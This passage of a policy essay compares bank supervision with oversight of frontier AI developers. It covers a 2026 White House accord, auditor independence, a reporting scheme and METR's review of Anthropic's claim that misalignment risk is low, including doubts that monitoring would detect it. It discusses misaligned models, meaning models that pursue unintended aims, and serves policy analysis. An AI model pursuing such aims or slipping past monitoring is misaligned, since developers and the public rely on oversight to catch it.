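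A bank's capital, by contrast, is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and accountants can check both figures against contracts and market prices. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such accounts and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. AI developers also have no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency. He accepts that ratios and buffers could therefore give false assurance, and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them. The paper reports no experiments.

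Mehta's buffers also differ from bank capital because they are preventive controls, which work only against the dangers they address. Capital of $6 million covers $6 million of losses even if nobody foresaw the cause. Another 1,000 hours of testing may make an accident less likely but pays for none of the damage. The reporting system looks more practical for now, because it can begin with descriptions of incidents and does not need a reliable score for every model.

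### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which resemble the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added:

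- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

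The wording on the internal team, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), does not require the team to be independent of senior management. Schuett considers that independence essential for internal audit.

The companies set dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. (The December list names SpaceX where Elon Musk had signed for xAI.) The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract. It may also hire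 its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

#### What the auditors may see

The auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That commitment does not specify whether they may examine unreleased models, training records or attacks that a classifier missed. It also does not define independence or promise to publish the results. Unless later standards settle these points, each company can negotiate them with the auditor it pays. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

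A control can also work as designed and still be useless. An auditor who checked only whether TD Bank's Zelle scenarios ran as designed would have passed them, even though hardly any customer could trigger them.

Some professional auditors want rules for their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord's independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, argues that rules would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

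#### What follows a breach

Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meets the companies to discuss their progress. When Trump announced the task force, he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the task force soon told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

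Courts may put more pressure on developers than the accord does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. But lawsuits usually begin after the harm and do not give outsiders the right to inspect a model beforehand.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Mehta argues that starting with a voluntary system gives lawmakers tested rules to build on. He also warns that a later government could take over the reporting system and use it to watch or coerce companies, so he would limit from the outset what data the government can collect and what it can use them for.

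### METR's review of Anthropic

An outsider can examine an AI developer's safety claims without legal powers. In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review did not cover the classifiers that stop people from misusing Fable 5, so it is not evidence of how well they work.

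In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion, which is a good argument for giving reviewers access to unpublished material.

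METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods would detect a high risk half the time and never raise a false alarm. A reassuring result would then lower that chance only to about 5%.

The conclusion may also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between July and the review's publication, and Fable 5.2 three weeks after the review came out. If the risk was low mainly because the models could not do enough harm, each more capable model weakens the argument that the risk is low. An argument based on strong safeguards might hold for longer.

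Bank regulators used to expect every model to undergo a critical review called effective challenge. By the standards of that review, METR had the skill and was willing to disagree in public, but it lacked the power to get things changed. It could embarrass Anthropic by publishing its criticism, but it could not order better monitoring or delay a release. Its independence is hard to classify. Schuett counts METR as an external auditor, although METR does not call itself an auditor, and he notes that some researchers would call a reviewer internal if it had a contract with the company.

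### Who can force a change

| Reviewer | Access to records | Power to force a change | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Legal right to inspect | Orders, fines, limits on growth | Government staff |
| Internal auditors, as Schuett proposes | Whatever the board secures for them | Only through the board | Employees who report to the board |
| Coordinator, as Mehta proposes | Voluntary reports at first | None unless lawmakers grant it | Government, with outside experts |
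| Auditors under the accord | Not specified | None announced | Hired by the developer |
| METR | Public report and some withheld examples | Publicity | Outside research group |

The European Union has gone further than the accord. Mehta points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. These duties apply mainly to models that developers put on the market, so they largely exclude tools that developers use only internally.

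The model guidance for banks is now a weak example to copy, because since April 2026 supervisors no longer criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. Bank examiners still have the powers in the table, but Bank of America and TD received their large penalties under binding laws on disputed payments and money laundering. Without similar laws, an AI developer that adopted the guidance would follow its procedures but wouldn't face such penalties.

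Critics of bank-style oversight can also point to failures by supervisors who had full powers. TD left most of its payments unmonitored for more than a decade while examiners visited the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed that March, found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. More access would not have solved that problem, because the supervisors already knew about many of the weaknesses.

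The authorities did eventually fine TD and restrict its growth, which nobody could do to an AI developer merely for breaking the accord.
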